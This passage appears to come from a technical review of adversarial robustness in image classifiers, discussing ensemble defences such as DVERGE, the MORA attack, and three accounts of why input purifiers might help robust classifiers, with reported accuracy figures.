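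The MORA attack could fool some ensembles of eight while five members still gave the right answer. An attacker can fool an ensemble that averages its members' outputs without fooling every member, so low transfer between members protects it less than expected. Voting was even weaker, although the attacker must then make at least half the members wrong. The DVERGE ensemble of eight kept 46.10% accuracy when it voted and 60.49% when it averaged raw scores.

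The results for DVERGE with adversarial training are the most relevant to a developer who already has a robust model. Yang and colleagues found that this combination had higher clean accuracy and resisted transferred attacks better than adversarial training alone, but was less robust to larger perturbations when the attacker had full access. They suggest that learning varied but fragile features leaves less of a network's limited capacity for robust ones. Yu and colleagues tested such ensembles at ε = 0.03, or about 8/255. As the number of members grew from three to eight, clean accuracy rose from 83.78% to 86.69%, but robust accuracy fell from 42.65% to 39.35%.

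### Three accounts of why a purifier should help

A purifier and a robust classifier can work well together even if they fail in the same ways. The purifier prepares the input for the classifier, and researchers have explained the expected gain from this in three ways.

One explanation is that the purifier shrinks the perturbation to a size that the classifier can tolerate. This could produce synergy in the strict sense. In the earlier example of an image at 0 on a line, an ordinary classifier that is right up to 0.4 and a robust one that is right up to 0.9 both fail when the attacker moves the image to 1. A purifier that halves every shift reduces this one to 0.5, where the ordinary classifier still fails but the robust one is right.

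Real purifiers also alter clean images, and this uses up some of the classifier's tolerance. Let e be the largest change that the purifier makes to a clean image's pixels, and suppose that it passes on at most a fraction k of any perturbation. Then

|g(x + δ) − x| ≤ e + k · ε

If the classifier tolerates changes up to ε, the purified image is certain to stay within that limit only if e ≤ (1 − k) · ε, where k is the fraction of the perturbation that remains after purification and e is the largest change the purifier makes to a clean pixel. For ε = 8/255, a purifier that halves every perturbation may change clean pixels by at most 4/255. A stronger purifier has a smaller k but usually a larger e, so removing more of the attack does not always help.

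If this account is right, purified images should be closer to the originals than the attacked images were, even for the worst perturbation. A tester could check this without a classifier by searching for the x′ that maximises |g(x′) − x|. The account is wrong for a given purifier if this largest distance exceeds ε and the stack still gains robustness, or if the distance shrinks and the stack gains none. The existing evidence is mostly against the account. AID-Purifier and Hedge Defense can double how far an attacker can move an image from the original, and Wang and colleagues' maps suggest that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect perturbations and only rarely restore the original pixels.

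Another account is that adversarial training makes the classifier tolerant of the purifier's errors. This predicts that a robust classifier loses less clean accuracy behind a purifier than an ordinary one does, which is what most of the measurements show. A purifier that consistently did more damage to robust classifiers than to ordinary ones would refute it. The account explains why a purifier works better with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one, but not why the stack should beat the robust classifier alone. It may even predict a loss, because the purifier's errors use up tolerance that the classifier needs against the attack. In the tests by Räber and colleagues, a compression purifier reduced robust models' accuracy more under attack than on clean images, as one would expect if the purifier's errors and the attack used up the same tolerance.

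The remaining account is that the two defences cover different attacks. If so, combining them should give little or no gain under the ℓ∞ attacks that the classifier trained on, and a large gain under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The other two accounts should apply to ℓ∞ attacks as well. This account is the best supported by tests of each defence alone, in which diffusion purifiers were far more accurate than robust classifiers under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

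However, the purifiers in those tests were paired with ordinary classifiers, and feature squeezing shows that combining complementary defences can still produce a weak one. A direct test would attack a diffusion purifier and a robust classifier together, end to end, using exact gradients under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. If the combination did no better than the robust classifier alone under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the account would be wrong. If it did much better under those attacks but much worse than the classifier alone under ℓ∞ attacks, adding the purifier would have replaced one weakness with another.
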